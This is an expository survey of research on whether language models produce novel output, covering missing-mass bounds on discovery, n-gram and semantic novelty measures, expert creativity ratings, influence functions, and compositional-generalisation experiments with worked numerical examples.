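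A model that passes such a test cannot simply be retrieving stored examples of each combination, which is evidence against the view that every behaviour of a language model was already somewhere in its training text. But the argument assumes that every individual skill appeared in that text, so it supports only what Boden calls combinational creativity and leaves open whether a model could acquire a skill that no writer had. It also assumes that skills are combined at random in text, which is doubtful because people combine some skills often and others almost never. The theorem describes average performance on text like the training text, so a model could do well on average while failing on the combinations that writers avoid.

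### Facts seen once

A scientific discovery also has to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how often a model's new statements will be true, using a method statisticians developed for counting species.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear in the notes only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is 12/100, or 12%. To see why, remove one record at random and treat it as the next observation. Its species is missing from the other 99 records exactly when it is one of the 12 species seen once. The total probability of everything not yet seen is called the missing mass. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a fact that appears once in a language model's training data a monofact, and define the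 monofact rate as the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate in 2024 to explain hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. They considered a calibrated model, which roughly means that statements it gives a certain probability have that probability on average. If 12% of the true distribution is missing from the training data, such a model should put about 12% of its probability on unseen statements. They also assumed that false unseen statements vastly outnumber true ones and that nothing in the data distinguishes them, so nearly all of the 12% must go to falsehoods. These assumptions are plausible for arbitrary facts, such as a book's publication date, which no general rule would reveal.

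Under the same assumptions, discovery is practically impossible for any learner. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore changed one assumption by dividing unseen statements into arbitrary ones and a smaller group, the frontier, of statements that are plausible given the data but still uncertain. Each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true. A chemist might put a compound similar to several known ones on the frontier and a random string of element symbols outside it.

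It follows that, for a model that makes statements from the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to false frontier statements lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes on average one false statement for each discovery, and if the chance is 10%, it makes nine.

Two bounds then connect discovery with the monofact rate, *μ*. Let *c* be the calibration error, *N* the number of training documents and δ the chance that a bound fails because the training sample was unusual. Let ρ be the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, and let *m* be larger the more that false statements outnumber true ones. If the grouping used to measure calibration keeps frontier statements apart from observed ones, the expected share of the model's statements that are discoveries is

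at most β × (*μ* + *c* + √(3 ln(3/δ)/*N*))

at least α × (1 − ρ) × (*μ* − *c* − 3e^(−*m*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*N*))

For example, take a million documents, a monofact rate of 20%, a calibration error of 2%, δ = 5%, α = 10%, β = 50% and ρ = 40%, with *m* large enough for its term to vanish. The upper bound is 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.0035), or about 11.2%. The lower bound is 0.1 × 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0054), or about 1.0%. If the monofact rate falls to 10% and nothing else changes, the bounds fall to 6.2% and 0.4%.

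Rare facts therefore have a benefit as well as a drawback, because the missing mass that leads to hallucinations is also the only possible source of discoveries. However, the theory assumes that a frontier exists, and the lower bound is useful only if the model finds it. If all of a model's unseen statements are arbitrary, ρ is 1 and the lower bound is zero. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so nobody can yet use the bounds to predict a real model's discovery rate.

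### Experiments with materials and DNA

They tested the predicted trend by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on data with different monofact rates. In the materials experiment, a model had to give an exact chemical formula from a list of elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal's geometry with the atoms' identities removed. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a copy from September 2025. In this experiment, a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, would count as two occurrences of the same combination, hydrogen and oxygen.

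The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on three separate sets of 10,000 examples for each of 11 monofact rates from 0% to 100%, then on 4,000 more examples with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. With 16 attempts per material, it found 21.3% of the new formulas at a monofact rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Without the crystal geometry it found fewer, but the share rose by almost the same amount, from 13.9% to 20.6%.

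In the genomics experiment, the models received a DNA sequence of 200 bases and had to find the single edit that would change its activity by given amounts in three types of human cell. The researchers used three training sets of 20,000 examples, again followed by 4,000 with written reasoning. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training example shared more than 150 bases with it. Discovery rose steadily with the monofact rate for both models, whether they had one attempt or 16.

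A set with more monofacts usually contains more variety, and that alone could explain the gain. The researchers therefore built sets of 10,000 materials that all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements. At a monofact rate of 0%, each combination appeared twice. At 40%, 4,000 combinations appeared once and 1,000 appeared six times each. Discovery still rose with the monofact rate. Repeating the second stage of training three or five times on the same data made calibration worse at high monofact rates, and the trend disappeared. This agrees with the lower bound, in which calibration error cancels the benefit of monofacts.

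The main result fits the theory less well. On unseen materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and false answers rose together, as the missing-mass argument predicts. On the 2025 materials, 98% to 99% of the model's output was already unseen at every monofact rate, so a higher rate could hardly increase that share. Instead, discoveries rose and false answers fell. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the data, since the theory covers only the distribution that produced the training set. The Good–Turing estimate also assumes a random sample, but the researchers selected examples to reach each monofact rate. The experiments are good evidence that training on rarer combinations helps these models with new materials, but weaker evidence that missing mass is the reason.

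"Discovery" also has a limited meaning in these experiments. The models had to recover an answer already on record, given many clues about it, and a formula new to the database may have appeared earlier in the scientific literature. To check for this, the researchers measured how well the models predicted the crystal data before the new training. The models predicted the test materials less well than the training materials, which makes it less likely that test materials were widely leaked into their original training data but doesn't rule it out.

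### The Novelty Horizon

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) claims that there is a formal limit to what language models can do. It places a task beyond a model's Novelty Horizon if the task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data's support (the set of points with a probability above zero), requires causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain, or concerns information from after the training data ends. The paper concludes that no increase in size or improvement in prompting will let a language model perform such tasks reliably.

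The test used an electrical experiment in which diodes limit the voltage during a short circuit. The researchers asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that would generate realistic measurements, once from basic circuit values and once with the full procedure, and compared the results with real readings. In real data, voltage and current never fit Ohm's law perfectly, because each measurement has its own noise. The typical mismatch was 5.78 × 10⁻³ ohms in the experiment. In the data generated from basic circuit values, it was 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, the size of a computer's rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the other. With the full procedure, the model produced data with far too many extreme values and kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, so it missed the range in which the diodes matter.

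These serious faults are a good reason not to accept generated data as a substitute for measurements, but they do not establish a general limit. Adding separate noise to two variables takes a few lines of code, so leaving it out does not prove that a model was unable to include it. A person asked to invent readings for an unfamiliar circuit might make similar mistakes.

The three conditions also have problems. Models often succeed outside the convex hull, as image classifiers do with ordinary test photographs. Xu and colleagues' linear networks provably extrapolate correctly beyond the hull, though they are not language models. The condition on causal reasoning is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can list the correlations that a large model has learned. If researchers infer from a failure that the necessary structure was missing, the condition can't be used to predict failures, because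 it fits any failure after the fact. The condition on later information is too broad, since a model trained on text up to 2025 can work out what day of the week 1 January 2040 will be. Kimuya and colleagues partly allow for this by restricting the condition to cases where the future departs from past patterns, but it then rules out little more than predicting unpredictable events.

### Support and sampling budgets

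The support of the training data also doesn't limit which strings a language model can produce. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each token's e^*z* by the sum of e^*z* over all tokens. Since e^*z* is always above zero, every token has some probability, and so does every finite string of tokens. Kimuya and colleagues' own description of language models includes this formula. Probabilities become zero only through extra steps such as top-*k* sampling, which discards all but the *k* most likely tokens.

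In this literal sense, a model can produce any sentence, including the correct statement of a theory that nobody has thought of yet, but so can a machine that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the random machine would produce a particular sequence of 20 tokens once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average, which in practice is never. A trained model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would produce the same sequence about once in a million attempts.

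It is therefore more useful to ask what a model can reach within a given number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For the trained model above, a million attempts give a 61% chance. Researchers use this quantity, called pass@*k*, in the debate over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Finding a right answer this way also depends on being able to recognise it. Checking a million candidates is feasible for proofs written in a formal language, which a program can check, but not for materials that a laboratory must first make.

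The answers a model can reach also depend on the prompt. Uzunoglu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b parts of a line of reasoning that Claude Opus 5 had written while given the correct formula. With no hints, gpt-oss-20b found the formula in 16 attempts for 27.8% of the test materials. The first quarter of the reasoning did not improve this result, but half of it raised the figure to 56.4%, and all of it to 97.3%. The weights and training data stayed the same, so a limit set by the training data alone could not explain the difference.

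## Comparing what models write with what they were trained on

Researchers with access to a model's training text can use search programs to check whether an output was already in it. They have to decide what counts as a match. Nearly every long output is new if only identical wording counts, but far fewer are if passages with the same meaning also count.

### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. "The ferry did not run" contains four 2-grams, or bigrams: "the ferry", "ferry did", "did not" and "not run". N-gram novelty is the share of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the training text. If three of these four bigrams are in the training text, the sentence's bigram novelty is 25%.

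*How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to four early language models, as part of a set of tests called RAVEN. Three of the models were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, GPT-2, on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 openings from texts outside its training set, writing about 1,000 words for each. The human baseline was the original continuation of each text.

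Short word sequences were less often new in the models' text than in human text. For the Wikipedia models, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17% to 22% and 31%. Sequences longer than six words were more often new in the models' text than in the human text, and the models copied fewer than 5% of their ten-word sequences. Using a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, the researchers found that 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a structure that no training sentence had, compared with 65% of the human sentences.

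The result for short sequences depended on the sampling method. The researchers normally sampled only from a model's 40 most likely next tokens. When they sampled from its full distribution, the text was more novel than the human text at every sequence length, but less coherent. Every setting that raised novelty lowered quality, which they estimated from how predictable the text was to another model.

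The models also copied some very long passages. In several cases, GPT-2's entire output of over 1,000 words was in its training data. Copied sequences of 100 words or more appeared there over ten times on average, while a typical 100-word sequence appears once. For example, the Wikipedia text includes 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and many of their sentences are the same. All three models trained on Wikipedia reproduced a passage that occurs 56 times in that text.

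GPT-2 also made up words. After a prompt containing the abbreviation "LHAW", which never appeared in its training data, it wrote "LHAWs". It could not have copied the plural, so it had probably learned a general rule for forming plurals. Applying a known rule to a new word is still recombination. The meanings were less reliable than the grammar. About 7% of GPT-2's new words clearly did not suit their context, compared with 0.1% of new words in the human text. For example, it described a "no-knockout" version of something as the version in which a person can be knocked out.

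### Matching by meaning

Exact matching makes a paraphrase look new. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The river froze last night, so the ferry did not run", and a model writes "The ferry stayed in port because the river iced over last night", which adds almost nothing to the original. Of the 11 bigrams (two-word sequences) in the model's sentence, only "the ferry", "the river" and "last night" occur in the original. Measured against that sentence alone, its bigram novelty is 8/11, or 73%, and its novelty for three-word sequences is 100%. A real corpus would contain some of the short sequences elsewhere, but probably not the longer ones.

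Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, a workshop paper, instead compared meanings. They used embeddings of whole passages, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The semantic novelty of an output is 1 minus its cosine similarity to the closest passage in the corpus.

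They estimated this in three stages, using two families of small open models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, whose pre-training text is public. In the first stage, retrieval, they cut the pre-training text into 512-token passages and computed an embedding for each. For each output, a search program then found the 100 passages with the most similar embeddings.

In the second stage, reranking, the researchers cut the outputs and the retrieved passages into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. A slower, more precise program then compared these chunks token by token and scored each output chunk by its best match. Most of the best matches came from the first 20 retrieved passages, so retrieving more than 100 would have made little difference.

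The third stage calibrates the scores. Even human text that is certainly absent from the corpus scores fairly high, because people often write similar things about the same subjects. Scores also vary with the text's length and subject. The researchers therefore divided each score by the median score of comparable human text. A calibrated score of 1 means an output is as close to the corpus as human writing usually is, and a higher score means it is closer and so less novel.

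In the ferry example, suppose the reranking program gives the paraphrase a score of 0.9, and unseen human sentences on similar subjects typically get 0.6. The calibrated score is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the paraphrase is much closer to the corpus than ordinary human writing is, even though almost none of its n-grams appear there.

The first of the three main findings was that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had suggested. Exact matches are already rare at ten words. In the semantic test, the models continued 1,210 human documents from the first 1,000 tokens of each. SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. For the larger SmolLM2 models, with 1.7 billion weights, the difference from human text was statistically significant at all ten chunk lengths, up to 500 tokens. Without a document to continue, both families wrote text closer to the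 corpus, although the similarity mostly fell as the chunks got longer.

The researchers also found that novelty depends on the task. They included only correct answers, to keep errors from counting as novelty. In school mathematics, most calibrated scores were close to 1, because there are few ways to set out a correct solution. Answers to questions about common misconceptions were much further from the corpus.

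The third finding was that models trained to follow instructions produced more novel text than their base models. When given the question of what happens if you swallow gum, the base version of SmolLM2 produced the answer that it is not harmful, which scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version produced a warning about a digestive blockage and advice not to swallow gum, which scored 0.51.

This third finding is weaker than it looks. The researchers searched only the pre-training text, so anything a model learned from its instruction examples could count as new. For example, when the tuned model was asked how many people are in its family, it replied that as an AI it has no personal experiences, and that reply scored 0.52. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning explicitly taught this behaviour. The gum example also raises doubts about the filter for correct answers. The test's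 reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system, so the more "novel" answer is misleading at best.

To compare the scores with human judgement, one person read 149 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each, and chose the more novel or creative answer in each pair. These choices agreed with the scores in 83% of cases. This supports the measure for this task, although the test was small because it relied on a single reader.

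### Combining originality with quality

Random words are new by either method, so several researchers have tried to measure novelty and quality together. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* had extended RAVEN's approach to larger datasets but, like RAVEN, focused on novelty alone. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, combine the share of new n-grams, *o*, with a quality score, *q*, using the harmonic mean:

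novelty = 2*oq*/(*o* + *q*)

The harmonic mean of originality and quality is low if either one is low. An output with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

The models had to finish a children's story, write a line of poetry on request, and solve a practical problem using unsuitable objects. The first version of the paper, *Beyond Memorization*, used 250 prompts for each task and had another language model, GPT-4o, rate the quality of the output. The researchers searched post-training data as well as pre-training text, which avoids the main weakness of the semantic study's comparison between base and tuned models.

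In poetry, 71% of the five-word sequences written by OLMo-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, were new, compared with 36% in the dataset's lines. The quality was almost equal, so the model had a higher novelty score (0.59 versus 0.36). On the practical problems, the model's solutions were about as original as the dataset's but lower in quality (0.62 versus 0.91), so its novelty score was lower (0.56 versus 0.73).

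The paper's first version concluded that text by language models is less novel than text by people. The second version, which used more models and better quality ratings, limits this conclusion to some base models. Part of the first version's evidence did not compare models with people, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the dataset of children's stories.

Larger models and post-trained models did better in the second version because their outputs had higher quality. Davydov and colleagues found that the smaller SmolLM2 models were more novel than the larger ones, but the semantic score measures only distance from the corpus, not quality. These findings are compatible because a larger model can write closer to its training data and still produce more text that is both good and new.

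Changing the temperature or the prompt had much less effect than changing the model. In the first version, raising the temperature made the text more original, but beyond a certain point quality fell so much that the combined score fell too. Asking the model for novel output raised scores slightly for stories and poems but lowered them for practical problems.

### What expert writers consider creative

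Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge individual expressions. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker* and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 passages from summaries of the same stories. The writers rated whether each marked expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. Including a smaller follow-up, they collected 8,618 ratings of 2,783 expressions.

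The researchers measured n-gram novelty by how surprising each word would be to someone who knew only the corpus. For each word, a program finds the longest run of words just before it that also occurs in the corpus, then calculates how often the word follows that run there. If "where blood" occurs 200 times and "gathers" follows it four times, "gathers" has a probability of 2%. The perplexity of an expression is 1 divided by the geometric mean of its words' probabilities. Two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/50 have a perplexity of 10.

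More surprising expressions were more likely to be creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of n-gram novelty (on a logarithmic scale). But in the most surprising quarter of expressions, about 91% of the ratings did not count as creative, and a quarter of all the creative expressions were less surprising than average. One of these was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised for its vivid metaphor and emotional foreshadowing.

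The 91% figure makes n-gram novelty look like a worse measure of creativity than it is, because creative expressions were rare everywhere. Raters called an expression novel in only 7% of all ratings, so the 9% that counted as creative in the most surprising quarter is somewhat above average. N-gram novelty is still a weak sign of creativity, and most of the expressions it picks out are merely unusual.

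The relationship between n-gram novelty and how well an expression fitted its context also differed between human and AI writing. In the human passages, surprising expressions fitted as well as others did. In the OLMo-2 passages, each standard deviation increase in novelty cut the odds of a good fit by about 38%, compared with about 16% for the older OLMo. Like GPT-2, these models apparently became less coherent as they moved away from familiar wording.

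In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each. The odds that an expression in these passages was creative were about half those for the human passages. One GPT-5 character says blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that scored high for n-gram novelty but did not fit its context. Ten passages are too few for a firm conclusion about such models, and the human passages were published *New Yorker* fiction, a much higher standard than ordinary human writing.

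The researchers also asked leading models to find the expressions that the experts had marked. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked expressions a model finds with the share of its choices that are right. GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 for novel expressions, but only 13.5 for expressions that did not fit their context. Random choices scored 9.6 and 2.3. This is a reason for caution about automatic quality ratings, since a model used as a judge may miss many of the faults that make unusual writing bad.

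### Tracing which documents influenced an answer

A model's output may depend more on training passages that look quite different from it than on one that matches it. In training-data attribution, researchers try to find out how a model's answer would have changed if certain documents had been missing from its training data. They could test this directly by retraining the model without each document in turn, but that would take far too much computation for a large corpus.

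Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. A document's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that describes how a small change in that weight would affect the document's log-probability. Training on the document pushes the weights roughly in the direction of its gradient. The answer has a gradient too. If the document counted slightly more in training, the log-probability of the answer would change in proportion to

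*g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

where *g* stands for the gradient. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training error rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and multiplying by its inverse allows for the fact that some directions are harder to move in than others.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and we ignore *H*. If a document's gradient is (3, 1) and the answer's is (2, −1), their product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so the document made the answer more likely. A document with the gradient (−1, 2) gives −4, so it made the answer less likely. Neither document needs to share any words with the answer.

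Finding the training documents that most influenced a model's answer can help show whether the model retrieved the answer or worked it out. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that reasoning depends on procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do a kind of task. Suppose a model correctly gives 2 as the slope of the line through the points (2, 3) and (6, 11). If it retrieved the answer, the most influential documents should contain that particular problem. If it used procedural knowledge, they should show how to calculate slopes in general, and the same documents should influence its answers to many other slope problems. A model that uses procedural knowledge could solve problems that nobody had written down, although its method would still come from people.

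Attribution takes a lot of computation even with this shortcut. Davydov and colleagues know of only one study that computed attribution scores for an entire pre-training corpus, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* by Chang and colleagues (2025), which examined factual questions. OLMoTrace, a tool from the same year, can search trillions of training tokens because it looks only for word sequences that match the output. It can find documents that contain the same wording but can't show that they caused the output.

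The Boat Race passage occurs 56 times in the training data, and each occurrence matches the models' output exactly. If one were removed, the models would probably still copy the passage from the other 55, but removing all 56 would very likely stop them. An estimate of influence therefore depends on whether it considers a single document or a whole group.

### Closed corpora and the choice of measure

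All these methods work best with the actual training text. Saakyan and colleagues did not have it for GPT-5 and Claude, so they could only estimate those models' n-gram novelty imprecisely. A match in a substitute corpus is still evidence that the wording is not new, but the lack of a match proves little, because a model trained on a private archive of books could reproduce a page from it and appear original.

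The choice of corpus may reverse a result. The Creativity Index, an earlier measure that searches a large collection of internet text, gave models lower scores after post-training on human preferences. When Padmakumar and colleagues searched the models' own training data, they found that post-training increased n-gram originality. They suggest the different corpora could explain the disagreement, but the first version of their paper compared only one base model with its post-trained counterpart.

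Semantic scores also depend on the human text used for calibration. When Davydov and colleagues replaced one set of approved human answers with another, the two instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models switched order, but instruction-tuned models still scored as more novel than their base models.

Neither measure shows how important a difference is. Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "The carbon atoms of benzene form an open string", and a model whose training data never mentioned Kekulé's ring writes "The carbon atoms of benzene form a closed ring". Five of the eight bigrams are the same, so the bigram novelty is 38%, about half that of the ferry paraphrase. The embeddings would probably be similar too, since the sentences have the same subject and most of the same words. But the second sentence contains a discovery, and recognising it takes some knowledge of chemistry. This is one reason other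 studies ask experts to rate research ideas.

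## Laboratory experiments with fully known training data

Even a search of the complete training text can miss a passage that expresses an idea in other words. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating all the training data themselves and training a model from scratch, so that they know exactly what they left out. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a typical example, uses an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 relations each, which makes 40,000 facts such as "A's wife is B". The model learns every fact through a simple question. It is also trained on two-step questions, such as where A's wife was born, but on none that involve a reserved set of 2,000 facts. It is then tested on two-step questions about the reserved facts. It can't rely on memorised answers to these questions, but it should succeed if it has learned to chain facts together.

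Researchers use similar designs to study training by reward and to test models in invented physical worlds. The data in these experiments is far simpler than human writing, so a failure may be due to the data rather than the model.

### New combinations of known words

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced an influential test of it, called SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate commands in a tiny language into actions, so that "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN. In one version, the network learns "jump" only on its own but other verbs in many combinations. It then has to translate commands such as "jump twice", which is easy for anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice".

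According to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review, networks of the time averaged 100% accuracy when the test commands were chosen at random, but 12.5% on a test that required a general rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that careful tuning improved results somewhat. *-CFQ* (2020), which used questions about a database, found that errors on new combinations kept falling as the training set grew, but the combinations remained difficult at every size tested.

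These failures seemed to support a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn that neural networks cannot systematically recombine known parts and are therefore poor models of the mind. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, answered this argument by training a standard network differently. The network practised on a long series of small problems in which word meanings kept changing, so it had to infer the meanings from a few examples and then combine them. Devitt reports in a New York University news release that the network did as well as human participants and better than GPT-4, then a leading language model.

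This result refutes the claim that a standard network cannot generalise systematically. However, the network was trained specifically for that skill, so the result does not show that a network would acquire it just by predicting ordinary text.

### Whether size or variety closes the gap

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations of task components as data and model size grew, as long as the training tasks covered enough of the possible tasks. When a network succeeded, a linear probe could identify a task's components from the network's internal activity. In image generators, how well a probe could do this correlated with failures to combine familiar concepts. The paper's first version had a stronger title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

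The condition about coverage matters because a larger dataset does not always contain more combinations. If every square in the training images is red and every circle is blue, a network can label them all correctly by colour alone. A million more images of the same kind would not teach it that shape is a separate property, but a few blue squares would. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount and diversity of image data separately and found that diversity, rather than amount, improved generalisation.

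Uselis and colleagues also proved that a network can generalise perfectly from a few combinations of properties if it represents each combination as a sum of separate parts, one for each property. The representation of a red square then equals that of a red circle, minus that of a blue circle, plus that of a blue square, so three familiar combinations determine the fourth. They tested two large image models, CLIP and DINO, on new combinations. Both did better than chance but made many mistakes, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

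A simulated robot was better at carrying out commands it had not practised when its vocabulary was more varied. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), the robot practised a third of the commands its vocabulary allowed and then tried the rest. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns (180 possible commands), it succeeded on 85.1% of the unpractised ones. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns (48 possible commands), it succeeded on 29%. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer practice commands, 16 compared with 60, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

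In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles built from combinations of simple transformations, models with 1 million, 5 million and 25 million weights generalised about equally well to new combinations after 100,000 training examples. This suggests that adding weights without adding variety may achieve little, but even the largest of these models is tiny, so much larger ones might still generalise better.

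### Step-by-step reasoning about letters

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this lets a model solve problems unlike those it was trained on. The problems use short letter strings and two main operations. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies a sequence of operations, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

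Models solved every new problem that used a practised sequence. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs (rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate) and tested them on the fourth, shift–shift. The training data included shifts in both the first and second positions, but the models got only 0.01% of the shift–shift problems completely right.

The errors suggest that the models substituted a familiar procedure. When the missing pair was rotate–rotate, they wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always the wrong answer, apparently because they followed the first rotation with a shift. For APPLE, that would give NCCYR and then CCYRN, but the correct answer is APPLE, since two rotations of 13 cancel out. Models trained only on rotate–shift and tested on shift–rotate always wrote the wrong intermediate string but still reached the right answer, because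 the two operations give the same result in either order.

In a harder test, models were trained only on problems that required two rotations in a row, then tested on problems that included a shift. They scored 0%, but this is weak evidence about their ability to reason, because nothing in the training data explained what a shift does, and a person with the same information could not have solved the problems either.

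Other tests changed the length or format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters and often added or dropped letters to produce four. Models trained only on one-step problems failed on two-step ones. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also reduced accuracy, and insertions reduced it the most.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with an upper limit on error, similar to one that Ben-David and colleagues proved. Apart from a small sampling term, this limit is the training error plus 2*B* times the distance between the training and test distributions, where *B* is the largest possible error on any problem and the distance ranges from 0 to 1. If the test uses a pair of operations that never occurs in training, the distance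 is 1, so the limit is at least twice the largest possible error and cannot be used to predict a failure.

Results from small models may not hold for large ones, but Zhao and colleagues found similar failures across models of between 62,000 and 3 billion weights that they trained from scratch. They saw the same trends when they fine-tuned two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. This is fairly good evidence that having too few weights did not cause the failures.

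The experiment does not address the lack of variety in the training tasks. A model trained on only three pairs of operations is unlikely to learn "do one thing, then another" as a general rule, whereas a large language model has seen an enormous number of procedures in its training text. The two existing models had this background, but they gave random answers in the letter world before fine-tuning, so they may not have connected the new tasks with anything they had learned earlier. Fine-tuning with a very small proportion of data from the missing combination (0.015%) was enough for models to generalise to it quickly. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models depend on similar examples, but it also suggests that the models had already learned most of what the new combination required. The study shows that writing out steps does not alone make a model's reasoning general, but it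 does not establish how general the reasoning of a widely trained model is.

### Playing better than every teacher

Zhang and colleagues also controlled the training data in their chess experiment. From about a billion online games, they kept only those by players below a chosen rating. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Both gained from sampling at a temperature near zero, which resembles taking a majority vote.

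A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. Suppose 101 voters choose between two moves, and each independently picks the better one 60% of the time. On average, 60.6 voters are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. A majority requires 51 votes, about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

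If 101 players each choose the right move 60% of the time, but always agree because they learned from the same book, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Voting can also do worse than a single player. If each player independently falls into a trap 60% of the time, the majority avoids it only about 2% of the time, and a model that always plays the most common move would fall into it every time.

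Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can also benefit from training on specialists. For example, one player might know the best of ten legal moves in half of all positions and a second player in the other half, with each choosing at random when they don't know. Each player then finds the best move 55% of the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other has a one in ten chance of choosing it, so the best move makes up 55% of the moves in the data and every other move 5%. A model that always plays the most common move therefore plays the best move every time.

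In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious mistake.

The model has a new ability in the sense that it wins more often than any of the players it learned from could. But Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors and say it is not evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's. Voting can make the model steadier than any player in the data, but it also suppresses good moves that nearly all of them miss. If 5% of players find a brilliant move and 50% play an ordinary one, a model at a temperature near zero will always play the ordinary one.

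Removing errors may not be the only way for a model to outperform the experts it learns from. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two others, selecting the right expert for each question and generalising beyond the skills of all the experts. It studies all three with simulated experts who each know part of an artificial collection of facts. Only generalisation would require the kind of recombination that SCAN and the letter problems test.

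### New images from old patches

Image generators can produce pictures far from any in their training data, and one theory of diffusion models predicts many of these pictures individually. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, it learns to estimate the original image from a copy with added noise.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) begin with a puzzle. If the training set is finite, the best possible estimate is a weighted average of the training images. Leaving out a rescaling step, the weight of each image is proportional to

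e^(−*d*²/2σ²)

where *d* is its distance from the current noisy image and σ² is the variance of the noise. If two training images have squared distances of 4 and 10, then at σ² = 1 the nearer one has about 20 times the weight of the other. At σ² = 0.25 it has about 160,000 times the weight. Each step also moves the picture towards the nearer image, which increases its advantage further. A network that performed its training task perfectly would therefore end up with an exact copy of one training image every time.

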